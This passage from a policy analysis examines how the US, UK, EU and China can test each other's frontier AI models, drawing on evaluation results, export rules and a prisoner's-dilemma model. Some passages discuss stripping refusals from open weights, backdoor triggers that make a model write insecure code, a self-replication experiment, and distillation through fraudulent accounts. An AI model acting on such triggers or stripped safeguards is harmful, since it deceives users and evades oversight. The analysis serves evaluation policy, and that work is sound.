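| September dialogue | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits; the leaders agreed to use that term | A "China-US AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Phoenix TV relays his remark; no Chinese official confirms it in these reports |
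| Human control | Humans must take part in major military decisions | AI should remain under human control |
| Guardrails | Trump says that he and Xi agreed on joint guardrails | Xinhua's reported wording is about preventing security risks together |

Both governments confirmed the dialogue and the channel in writing. Their accounts differ most on what American officials announced orally after Shenzhen. Trump and Bessent may have described those talks accurately, since leaders often agree on more in conversation than their staff write down. But a promise that appears only in one side's remarks is weak evidence that a Chinese regulator will act on it, and "joint guardrails" could mean anything from shared principles to mutual inspection.

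### What an exchange of testing practices involves

The Straits Times quoted Bessent as saying in a prepared speech that the two sides "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is one official's prediction and commits neither government to anything. The exchange he described would cover methods for testing models before release, and he did not say that either side would test the other's models. Phoenix TV's vaguer Chinese summary omits "before their release" and has him hoping for an exchange of "testing norms" for large models.

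An exchange like this could be useful even without access to any models. Suppose CAISI and a Chinese laboratory compared how they test whether a model can break into a computer network. They would first describe what tools the model gets, how long it may run, how many attempts it has and what counts as success. These details can greatly change the result. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). A laboratory that counts any success in ten attempts would therefore make the same model look far more alarming than one that reports the average success rate.

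The two institutes could then share a practice network with planted flaws. Each would run the test at home on its own country's models, then compare scores with the other. This would show whether their methods gave similar answers, but each side would have to trust the other's reported score. Sacks's complaint about verification applies here because a government that wanted to hide a dangerous model could leave it out of the comparison or test a weaker version.

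Access would be a further step, in which CAISI's staff put their own questions to a Chinese model or Chinese staff did the same with an American one. It would require the two sides to agree on matters such as who may see the results, whether the tester gets a version with reduced safeguards, and which Chinese ministry approves the arrangement. None of the reported agreements covers any of these.

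Comparing methods would be easy for Beijing at first, since TC260 and NIST already publish documents on how to test models. Sharing other material, especially test questions about weapons, could be more sensitive. China might benefit considerably, because its filing procedure has no test for hacking or biological risks. If Chinese regulators adopted a foreign test for these, developers would have results that foreign governments care about, and those governments could ask for the results without asking for the model.

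The choice of officials also affects how far the talks can go. He Lifeng's trade mechanism brings in MOFCOM, which would be a useful ally for a developer seeking permission to work with foreign testers. Detailed work on testing would need people from CAISI and probably from the CAC or TC260.

The incident channel is even further from giving foreign testers access to unreleased models, because it would operate after something had gone wrong. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American power company's network, Washington could use the channel to ask whether the attack was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche cited this sort of confusion in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as a reason to have a hotline. Nothing in the published wording would oblige Beijing to let American experts examine the agent afterwards, although a serious incident might persuade both governments to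 allow it.

### The November dialogue and the Miami summit

China and the United States confirmed that their next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. Their teams had met several times, online and in person, to prepare the agenda and discuss participants. Searches up to early December found no report that the dialogue happened. It may have gone ahead quietly or been postponed, so it is still unclear whether the officials discussed testing.

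The joint statement by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin from their talks in Shenzhen dealt with UN reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The article does not list AI among the topics. It also reports that the American and Chinese militaries are still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, a much older subject than AI, and that progress has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves.

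Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia. On 30 November, American departments warned companies that new Chinese regulations could lead to the seizure of their assets if they complied with American sanctions, and that some staff might face restrictions on entering or leaving China. MOFCOM accused Washington of double standards. The warning was about businesses, but a foreign institute planning to send testers to a developer's offices would have to consider the same risk. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. Because the AI dialogue runs through the trade talks, a quarrel over rare earths or tariffs could interrupt it.

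## What each side can test today without the other's consent

The American and Chinese governments can each test some of the other's models without permission, even if their talks produce nothing on testing, but the Americans and the British can test far more than the Chinese can. Top American models are mostly closed, while comparable Chinese ones are mostly open-weight, according to The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI*. A tester in London can therefore download a Chinese model close to the frontier and run it on its own machines, while a tester in Shanghai can do this only with weaker American models. A deal on access would be useful only if it let testers examine more than they can now.

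### Downloading a Chinese model to test it

Z.ai, a Beijing company, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran the model on its own cloud servers. Z.ai did not have to agree to the test and could not see the questions. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on two public tests. The report is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release.

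Holding the weights also let CAISI use its private tests, such as PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. If CAISI sent those questions through a developer's API, the developer could train its next model on them.

CAISI turns many test scores into one number with a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ, and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success is:

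p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rates models on a scale where a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

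CAISI measures the gap in months by finding the American model with a similar score and counting the time between the two releases. V4 Pro came out in April 2026 and performed much like GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

| Chinese model | Tester | American models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
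| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

DeepSeek's own figures, however, show V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, but it scored 44% on PortBench against 60% for Opus 4.6, and 46% against 63% on a set of abstract puzzles that is also mostly private. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results. The most likely explanation is that developers train on material resembling the public tests, which raises their models' scores on those tests more than on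 tests they haven't seen.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag depends on its choice to count each of five subjects equally. In mathematics alone, V4 Pro shows no lag. CAISI estimated the model's only cyber score, 32%, from a sample of the tasks, so the eight-month figure is weak evidence about hacking in particular.

### Results on hacking

The fullest study of hacking ability is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks and gave each model five attempts at each task. The easiest tasks suit someone with no security training, and the hardest need an expert with ten years' experience. UK AISI also tested the models in simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 computers. The full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about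 20 hours.

The two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. UK AISI puts less trust in the network results, because it has fewer networks than short tasks and cannot always tell why a model got stuck. On the networks, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it came out. At advertised prices, though, one run cost an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models.

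UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the Chinese models because it did not tune its setup to get their best performance. The study also covered only hacking, not biological weapons.

The joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, published the same month, had a weaker basis. K3's weights were not yet public, and UK AISI and CAISI based its overall cyber score on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never reached the most serious outcome, being able to run code of its choice on the target, which the best American models reached in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

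On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that can finish the attack is a danger to small, badly protected companies but might fail against a well-guarded one.

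Irregular, a private security company, reached a similar view of K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but solved none of the challenges in the company's hardest set.

The same model can get slightly different scores on the same test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment of K3 two weeks later. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with the leading American models, but it is a reason not to read much into gaps of two or three points.

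### Results on safeguards

Testers can also use the weights to study refusals. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, and the model refused most of them. It never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same skills but don't state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and in more detail.

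CAISI tested the published model with its trained refusals intact, though it notes that anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove them. The refusal results therefore better reflect what a careless user would get from the model than what a determined one would, and capability scores measured with the refusals in place may be too low. CAISI could have removed the refusals itself without asking Z.ai. A government needs the developer's consent to get a reduced-safeguard version of an American model, but it can make one from any open-weight Chinese model.

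The 2025 evaluations are now mainly of historical interest. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* rated DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. By May 2026 the finding on cost no longer held, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of the seven tests that CAISI compared. In December 2025, CAISI (2025) also measured how often Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party positions, which has more to do with political influence than with dangerous capabilities.

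### What testing after release misses

These tests come too late to affect the release. Anyone could copy GLM-5.2 during the 22 days before CAISI's report. In *Red Lines* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each major release. That would give defenders an earlier warning, but the weights would already be public.

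Testers can sometimes use a short gap between a model's release and the publication of its weights, as they did with K3. Moonshot left a similar gap with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in late October and whose weights it had published by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). In principle, an alarming test result during the gap could persuade a developer to hold the weights back. But the gap exists only if the developer chooses to leave one, and the K3 tests were limited because the testers had only hosted access. UK AISI and CAISI are not known to have published a test of K3.1 Pro. CAISI may be testing without publishing, since the AP reported in November that it had stopped releasing its research.

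Foreign testers cannot test models that are never released. Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On the company's own cyber test, the released model scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. Foreign testers can check the first score, at least roughly, by running their own tests on the weights, but they cannot check the second. If the stronger version still exists, Moonshot could use it internally, supply it to a customer or lose it to a thief, and no foreign government would have measured what it can do.

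Testers can also learn little from the weights about how a developer trained a model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Testers can't settle that with benchmark scores, though they might with the developer's training records. The committee also warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. For instance, a developer could train a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. Testers with the weights can search for such a trigger, but they may never guess the phrase, so finding nothing would not prove that the model has no trigger.

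Developers could fill some of these gaps by publishing more. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests. Laboratories can also remove what they have published. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, all of which it said were already public. It later removed the list and said that future findings would go through state databases.

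### If the largest Chinese models stopped being open

Some leading Chinese models are already closed, including Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. ByteDance has generally kept its strongest Doubao models on its own servers, and Alibaba did the same with earlier versions of its top "Max" line, such as Qwen3-Max in 2025. Foreign governments can test such models only as customers, and a model may change from one week's test to the next.

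The other route remains open so far, and the best recent evidence is Moonshot's publication of K3.1 Pro, three weeks after China began requiring companies to register exports of listed AI technology. It was unclear at the time whether the new rules would apply to the model's weights, according to the business outlet Inc. Russia. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts warned in July that Beijing might soon change its approach to open-weight models. However, the draft export rules still promise automatic licences for open releases.

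Chinese AI companies could restrict foreign testers' access to their models before the government does. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. That is a sensible safety policy, but if Moonshot built the world's best hacking model, it would probably weaken the model before publishing it or keep it closed. Foreign testers would then lose access to the Chinese model they most wanted to examine.

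Losing open weights would matter less if Chinese models fell further behind, because Western testers would be more likely to have already seen the same abilities in an American model. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported an estimate that the gap could be up to nine months, compared with Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months. Testers would still not know about any ability that only the Chinese model had.

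### What Chinese testers can reach

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies based in China or another unsupported region. The ban on using Claude now covers a Chinese laboratory's subsidiary in Singapore.

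People in China get around these bans with foreign accounts and with resellers who pass their requests through servers abroad. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the US cyber defence agency, CISA, accused Chinese developers of large-scale extraction from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on such extraction. If Anthropic's count is roughly right, a determined Chinese tester could get access to Claude. The 30,000 questions in the earlier example of a UK AISI test would be about 0.2% of the messages Anthropic counted.

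But this would be a poor way to test safety. The tester gets the public version, whose filters block many of the most informative questions. A reseller might quietly substitute a cheaper model, which would make the scores meaningless. Anthropic could close the accounts halfway through, and it strengthened its defences against extraction in October. A Chinese state laboratory that published the results would also be admitting to breaking the developer's terms.

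The most capable American models are even harder to reach. A US order in June 2026 limited foreign nationals' use of Anthropic's top models. A rule based on nationality can affect Chinese researchers even in London or California. Anthropic also reportedly refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, its model line with unusually strong hacking skills. Even UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September. Chinese officials who worry about American models attacking Chinese networks therefore have to rely on what American companies and American and British testers publish.

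Chinese testers can download American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama, and do everything with them that CAISI did with GLM-5.2, including removing refusals. In a well-known test of this kind in December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B each to make a working copy of itself on a computer (*Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, 2024). Llama succeeded in five of ten attempts, and Qwen in nine.

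The title overstates the experiment's result. The researchers told the models to copy themselves and gave them the tools to do it. The models did not have to break out of a secured laboratory or steal their own weights, and copying files and starting a program is ordinary work for a coding agent. Still, the experiment shows how much a Chinese university could learn about an American model without any contact with Meta.

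The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) was broader and included closed American models as well as open ones. It assessed seven kinds of risk, among them hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. It put no model in the red zone, and none in the yellow zone for hacking, but most reached yellow for their ability to persuade people.

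Those results are from July 2025, and the hacking finding is badly out of date. In April 2026, UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Chinese researchers could repeat the tests on newer public models, but the safeguards on those models would probably hide much of the change. If a Chinese government body regularly tests American models, it does not seem to publish the scores.

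| Model | What the other side's testers can do without consent | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Americans and British can run private tests, remove refusals and study the weights | From the day the weights are public |
| Chinese, on sale before its weights are published (Kimi K3 in July) | Americans and British can test the public version through an account | Between launch and publication, about 11 days for K3 |
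| Chinese closed (ERNIE 5.0) | Americans and British can test the public version through an account | After launch, while the account lasts |
| Chinese unreleased | Nothing beyond what the developer reports | Never |
| American open-weight (gpt-oss, Llama) | Chinese testers can run private tests, remove refusals and study the weights | From the day the weights are public |
| American closed, on general sale | Chinese testers can question the public version only by getting around the developer's ban | After launch, until the developer closes the account |
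| American closed, limited to selected users (Mythos 5.1) | Chinese testers can read published results | After a developer or foreign institute publishes them |
| American unreleased | Nothing beyond what the developer or its testers report | Never |

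## What Chinese developers would gain and lose by opening unreleased models

Foreign testers can already do a lot with published Chinese weights. Opening an unreleased model would also give them time with it before launch and perhaps a version with reduced safeguards. For a company such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, the rewards would probably be modest and mostly commercial. The risks include American sanctions and trouble with its own government.

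### What the companies have promised

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

Z.ai and the other signatories of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) promise to assess a model's risks before releasing it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The text gives three examples of outside evaluators: independent third parties, "their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Z.ai is China. Because these are only examples,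 Z.ai could invite a British institute without breaking its promise, but it has not promised to admit any foreign government. UK AISI best fits the third example, which depends on Beijing's approval.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax, signed a separate set of commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised that "red-teaming experts", who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would test models before each release or update. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says these commitments closely mirror the Seoul commitments. The comparison is fair for red-teaming, but the full text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) does not mention outside evaluators or foreign governments.

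The Seoul signatories also promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out which risks they would not accept, by the Paris summit of February 2025. More than a year later, Z.ai said in a survey for the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it still had not published one. The index found none from Alibaba or DeepSeek either.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | Safety framework published by June 2026 | Independent testing before release |
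|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Signed May 2024 | Signed | No | None commissioned |
| Alibaba | Not a signatory by February 2025 | Signed | No | No public mention |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory by February 2025 | Signed | No | No public mention |
| MiniMax | Joined February 2025 | Signed | Not in the index | Not in the index |
| Moonshot | Not a signatory by February 2025 | Not among the first 17 | Not in the index | Not in the index |

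The last column matters most here because, if Z.ai does not hire independent testers of any nationality, letting a foreign government test its unreleased models would be a very large first step. Chinese companies are not the only ones that may lack such testing, since the index found no public mention of it by the French company Mistral.

### Customers and cheaper expertise

Chinese models already have a price advantage abroad. In September, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Global Times. A foreign bank that still chooses the American model may be paying partly for trust, and a favorable report from a respected institute could help persuade it to switch.

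But the developer would need the right to publish the report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a confidentiality agreement covers pre-release test results, and that CAISI and UK AISI sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. A Chinese company that accepted the same terms might have nothing to show its customers.

Chinese developers can also sell through foreign clouds without a government test. Amazon began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on its Bedrock service in October, according to the company, and Microsoft already offered DeepSeek's R1. Neither model is known to have gone through a foreign government's test before release. The commercial case for testing is stronger for a closed model, because customers can't run it on their own servers or inspect it.

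The more certain gain is technical help. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards and details of its monitoring system so that the testers could find weaknesses more easily. Z.ai said in the same survey that its safety team had "10+" technical staff, who work on immediate product safety. Free help from specialists in biological weapons or hacking would be very useful to a team of that size, especially before the company published a model's weights.

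Opening an unreleased model to foreign government testers would take time. The longest access that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported giving an outside tester was between two and three weeks. Moonshot planned only 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. A developer could start the tests on an earlier version, as OpenAI did, but the model's final training might then change the results.

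### Whether a good result could lift a ban

On 24 July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security signed an order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies, which it made public on 19 October. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), so an agency probably can't keep using DeepSeek's R1 through Microsoft.

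DHS gave several grounds:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government extensive access to private companies' systems.
- Creating an account hands over personal data, and the company may track users' devices.
- Prompts from government staff or contractors could carry sensitive information to China.
- The models may contain malware or other weaknesses, and researchers found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.
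- The models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, a ground reported in MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

Even if DeepSeek gave CAISI three weeks with its next model and the results were excellent, they would not address the first three grounds, which concern where data goes and who can demand it. They would only partly address the fourth, because testers can miss a hidden trigger and the app's flaws are not in the model. Harmful content is the only complaint that a model evaluation can measure well.

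The procedure also leaves little room for such evidence. Agencies can ask for an exception, but they must explain why they need one, for example because the order affects a critical function. DHS will review the order within a year and annually after that, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The 2018 law behind the order lets a named company contest it, but a good safety score would be a weak argument against grounds that are mostly about China's legal system. A bill proposed in Congress in June 2025 would let banned AI systems come off a list, as FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reported. Since the list would cover AI from "foreign adversaries", ownership would presumably count for more than test results.

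The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has banned DeepSeek from government devices. Its treatment of Z.ai is also discouraging. In January 2025, eight months after Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, the department put the company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, for allegedly helping China's military. Z.ai denies military ties, and testing its model could not show whether the allegation is true.

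A good test result would be more likely to persuade a buyer that worries mainly about the model's behaviour. A European company that ran GLM on its own servers, for instance, would already have dealt with the risk of data reaching China, and a report on hidden triggers and insecure code might reassure it.

### Methods, and the accusation of copying

A tester with hosted access sees the model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning, which OpenAI shows to evaluators who need it. That reasoning is valuable to anyone who wants to copy the model. A developer that publishes its weights would lose only a few weeks' lead by showing testers this reasoning, because anyone can generate the same text after release. The loss would last much longer for a company that keeps its best model closed.

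Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, increases the fear of exposure. Companies often do this with their own models, but the dispute is over doing it covertly with someone else's. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies dated the practice back to at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

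MOFCOM called the US claims of malicious distillation groundless, described distillation as "a common practice", and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Bessent had already said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

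Each of the six companies would have to consider whether a safety test could produce evidence against it. The advisory urged American developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspected distillation. Finding some of those altered answers in an unreleased Chinese model would be a strong sign of copying. An unfinished version might also show traces that later training removes, such as calling itself Claude. A promise from CAISI to use the results only for safety would not reassure the companies much, since staff from other agencies can join its evaluations.

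How much this matters depends on what the company hands over. Testers can look for the same signs in any open-weight model after release, so early access to a nearly finished one would add little. Training records and early versions would add much more, but the company could leave them out of the deal. An innocent company could in principle clear its name by opening its records, but it would be giving some of its most valuable documents to its main rivals' government in response to an accusation that Beijing has already dismissed.

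### Trouble at home

The Manus case is the best indication of how far Beijing will go to control an AI company's dealings abroad. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of the start-up, even though Manus had moved to Singapore. The next month they introduced broader rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data, according to Mint. Earlier in the year, they had also investigated whether several AI start-ups that expanded abroad had broken export law.

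The case suggests that running a safety test through a subsidiary in Singapore would not put it out of officials' reach, and that officials may act after a deal has been signed, so a developer that heard no objection beforehand could still face one later. But the case doesn't show that Beijing would punish a developer for admitting UK AISI. A safety test is a much smaller matter than a takeover, since nobody acquires the company and the testers' access ends.

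In January 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, according to the Future of Life Institute. If that instruction still applies, DeepSeek is very unlikely to invite a foreign government to test its unreleased models on its own initiative.

Chinese leaders could also press a company to take part in a test if they wanted one as a diplomatic gesture, and the company would find it hard to refuse. It would then have the government's protection at home, which would matter more to it than any term in a contract with the tester.

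### The European Union's compulsory route

The European Union can demand access that American and British testers have to request. Its AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 92 lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate such a model to check whether the company complies with the Act when documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission may ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

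The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations (Article 51). Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about twice that.

A company that refuses access risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A start-up with a turnover below €500 million would face a maximum of €15 million. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for not complying.

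These powers do not extend to a model that is still in development. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a matching exception. The Commission may still hear about the model early, because Article 52 requires a provider to notify it within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. This notice does not give the Commission access to the model.

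Once an open-weight model is released, the Commission could download it like anyone else, so its powers would be most useful for getting access to closed models and to documents about how a company trained either kind. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they placed on the EU market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, into line with the Act.

A demand from the Commission could force a Chinese developer to break either Chinese or EU law. If Chinese officials decided that Article 36 of the Data Security Law covered the AI Office, the developer would need Beijing's approval before handing over data stored in China. The EU could then fine the developer if approval did not come in time.

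The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI rules, and no Chinese company was on its list of signatories that August. The code expects developers of the riskiest models to bring in independent evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute, it also bars signatories from storing or analysing those evaluators' test runs without express permission.

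DeepSeek took a harder line with a different European regulator. When Italy's data protection authority questioned it in January 2025, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. That dispute was about privacy and predated the Commission's new powers. A company with European customers on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud would find that argument much harder to defend.

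### What a company could decide alone

A Chinese developer is free to publish a safety framework or its own test results, within the limits of secrecy law, and to sign foreign commitments. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, endorsed the Seoul commitments in a British government press release, and in October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. Neither step is known to have hurt the company in China.

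A Chinese developer could probably also hire private testers without asking for permission, at least if the testers were Chinese. Remote testing by a private foreign firm would be legally simpler than testing by a government institute because Article 36 would not apply, though a cautious developer would still consult MOFCOM. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all use private evaluators such as Apollo Research. If a Chinese developer wanted foreign customers to trust an unreleased model, private testing would be the easiest place to start, and the testers would have no power to ban or sanction the developer.

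No rule clearly requires a Chinese company to get permission before giving CAISI or UK AISI hosted access to an unreleased model, but a company that did so without permission would risk its filings and its standing with regulators for fairly small gains. Sending weights abroad would require registration now and probably a licence later, so a company could not legally do that on its own.

Chinese developers can refuse foreign testers, since no American, British or EU law gives testers a right to examine a Chinese model before release. A developer that wants to avoid the European Commission's evaluations after release can stay out of the European market.

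## Whether one-sided access could last

If Beijing let a foreign institute test an unreleased Chinese model without Chinese testers getting similar access to American models, the arrangement would last only while the Chinese side gained more from it than it lost. Britain's access to American models has survived, with interruptions, because American developers get useful work out of it and the two countries are allies. China has no such alliance with the United States, and nothing Washington seems likely to offer is both attractive and dependable. Mutual access would be more stable in principle, but the American side would have less reason to keep to it because it can already test many Chinese models once their weights are public.

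### A game with invented numbers

A small game, in the economist's sense, makes these claims easier to check. Its numbers are invented. Each time one side opens an unreleased model to the other's testers:

- the tester gains b = 3, by learning early what a rival's model can do;
- the opener bears a cost c = 2, which covers staff time, exposed methods and the risk that someone uses the results against it;
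- both sides gain s = 1 in shared safety, for example because the developer fixes a dangerous flaw before release.

A side that opens alone gets s − c = −1, while the tester gets b + s = 4. If both open, each gets b + 2s − c = 3, with s counted twice because testers have examined two models.

| | The other side opens | The other side stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| You open | You get 3, they get 3 | You get −1, they get 4 |
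| You stay closed | You get 4, they get −1 | Both get 0 |

Each side does better this round by staying closed, whatever the other does, but both would rather open together than both stay closed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A country that opens its models without getting access in return avoids a loss only if s is at least c, or if someone makes a side payment m large enough that s + m is at least c. With these numbers, m must be at least 1. The payment also has to recur, because without it the country would lose 1 again at the next release.

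### Repeated dealings

Developers release new models every few months, so the two sides would meet again. Let d be the weight a side puts on the next round relative to this one, which reflects both its patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A perfectly patient government that saw a 40% chance of a trade quarrel ending the deal before the next model would have d = 0.6.

Suppose that any breach ends access for good. A side that keeps the deal gets 3 every round, worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A side that tests the other's model and then closes its own gets 4 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the deal is worthwhile if 3/(1 − d) is at least 4, which means d must be at least 1/4, or (c − s)/(b + s) in general. This threshold is low, and two governments that expected to deal with each other for several years would easily meet it.

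Published weights give the American side less reason to keep the deal. American testers can download leading Chinese models after release, which might already give them f = 2 of the 3 they would get from early access. They would keep that 2 if the deal collapsed. Breaking it would therefore bring them 4 now and 2 in every later round, so the American side needs d of at least 1/2. The formula for the minimum d becomes (c − s)/(b − f + s). The Chinese side's minimum stays near 1/4 because the American weights it can download are much weaker.

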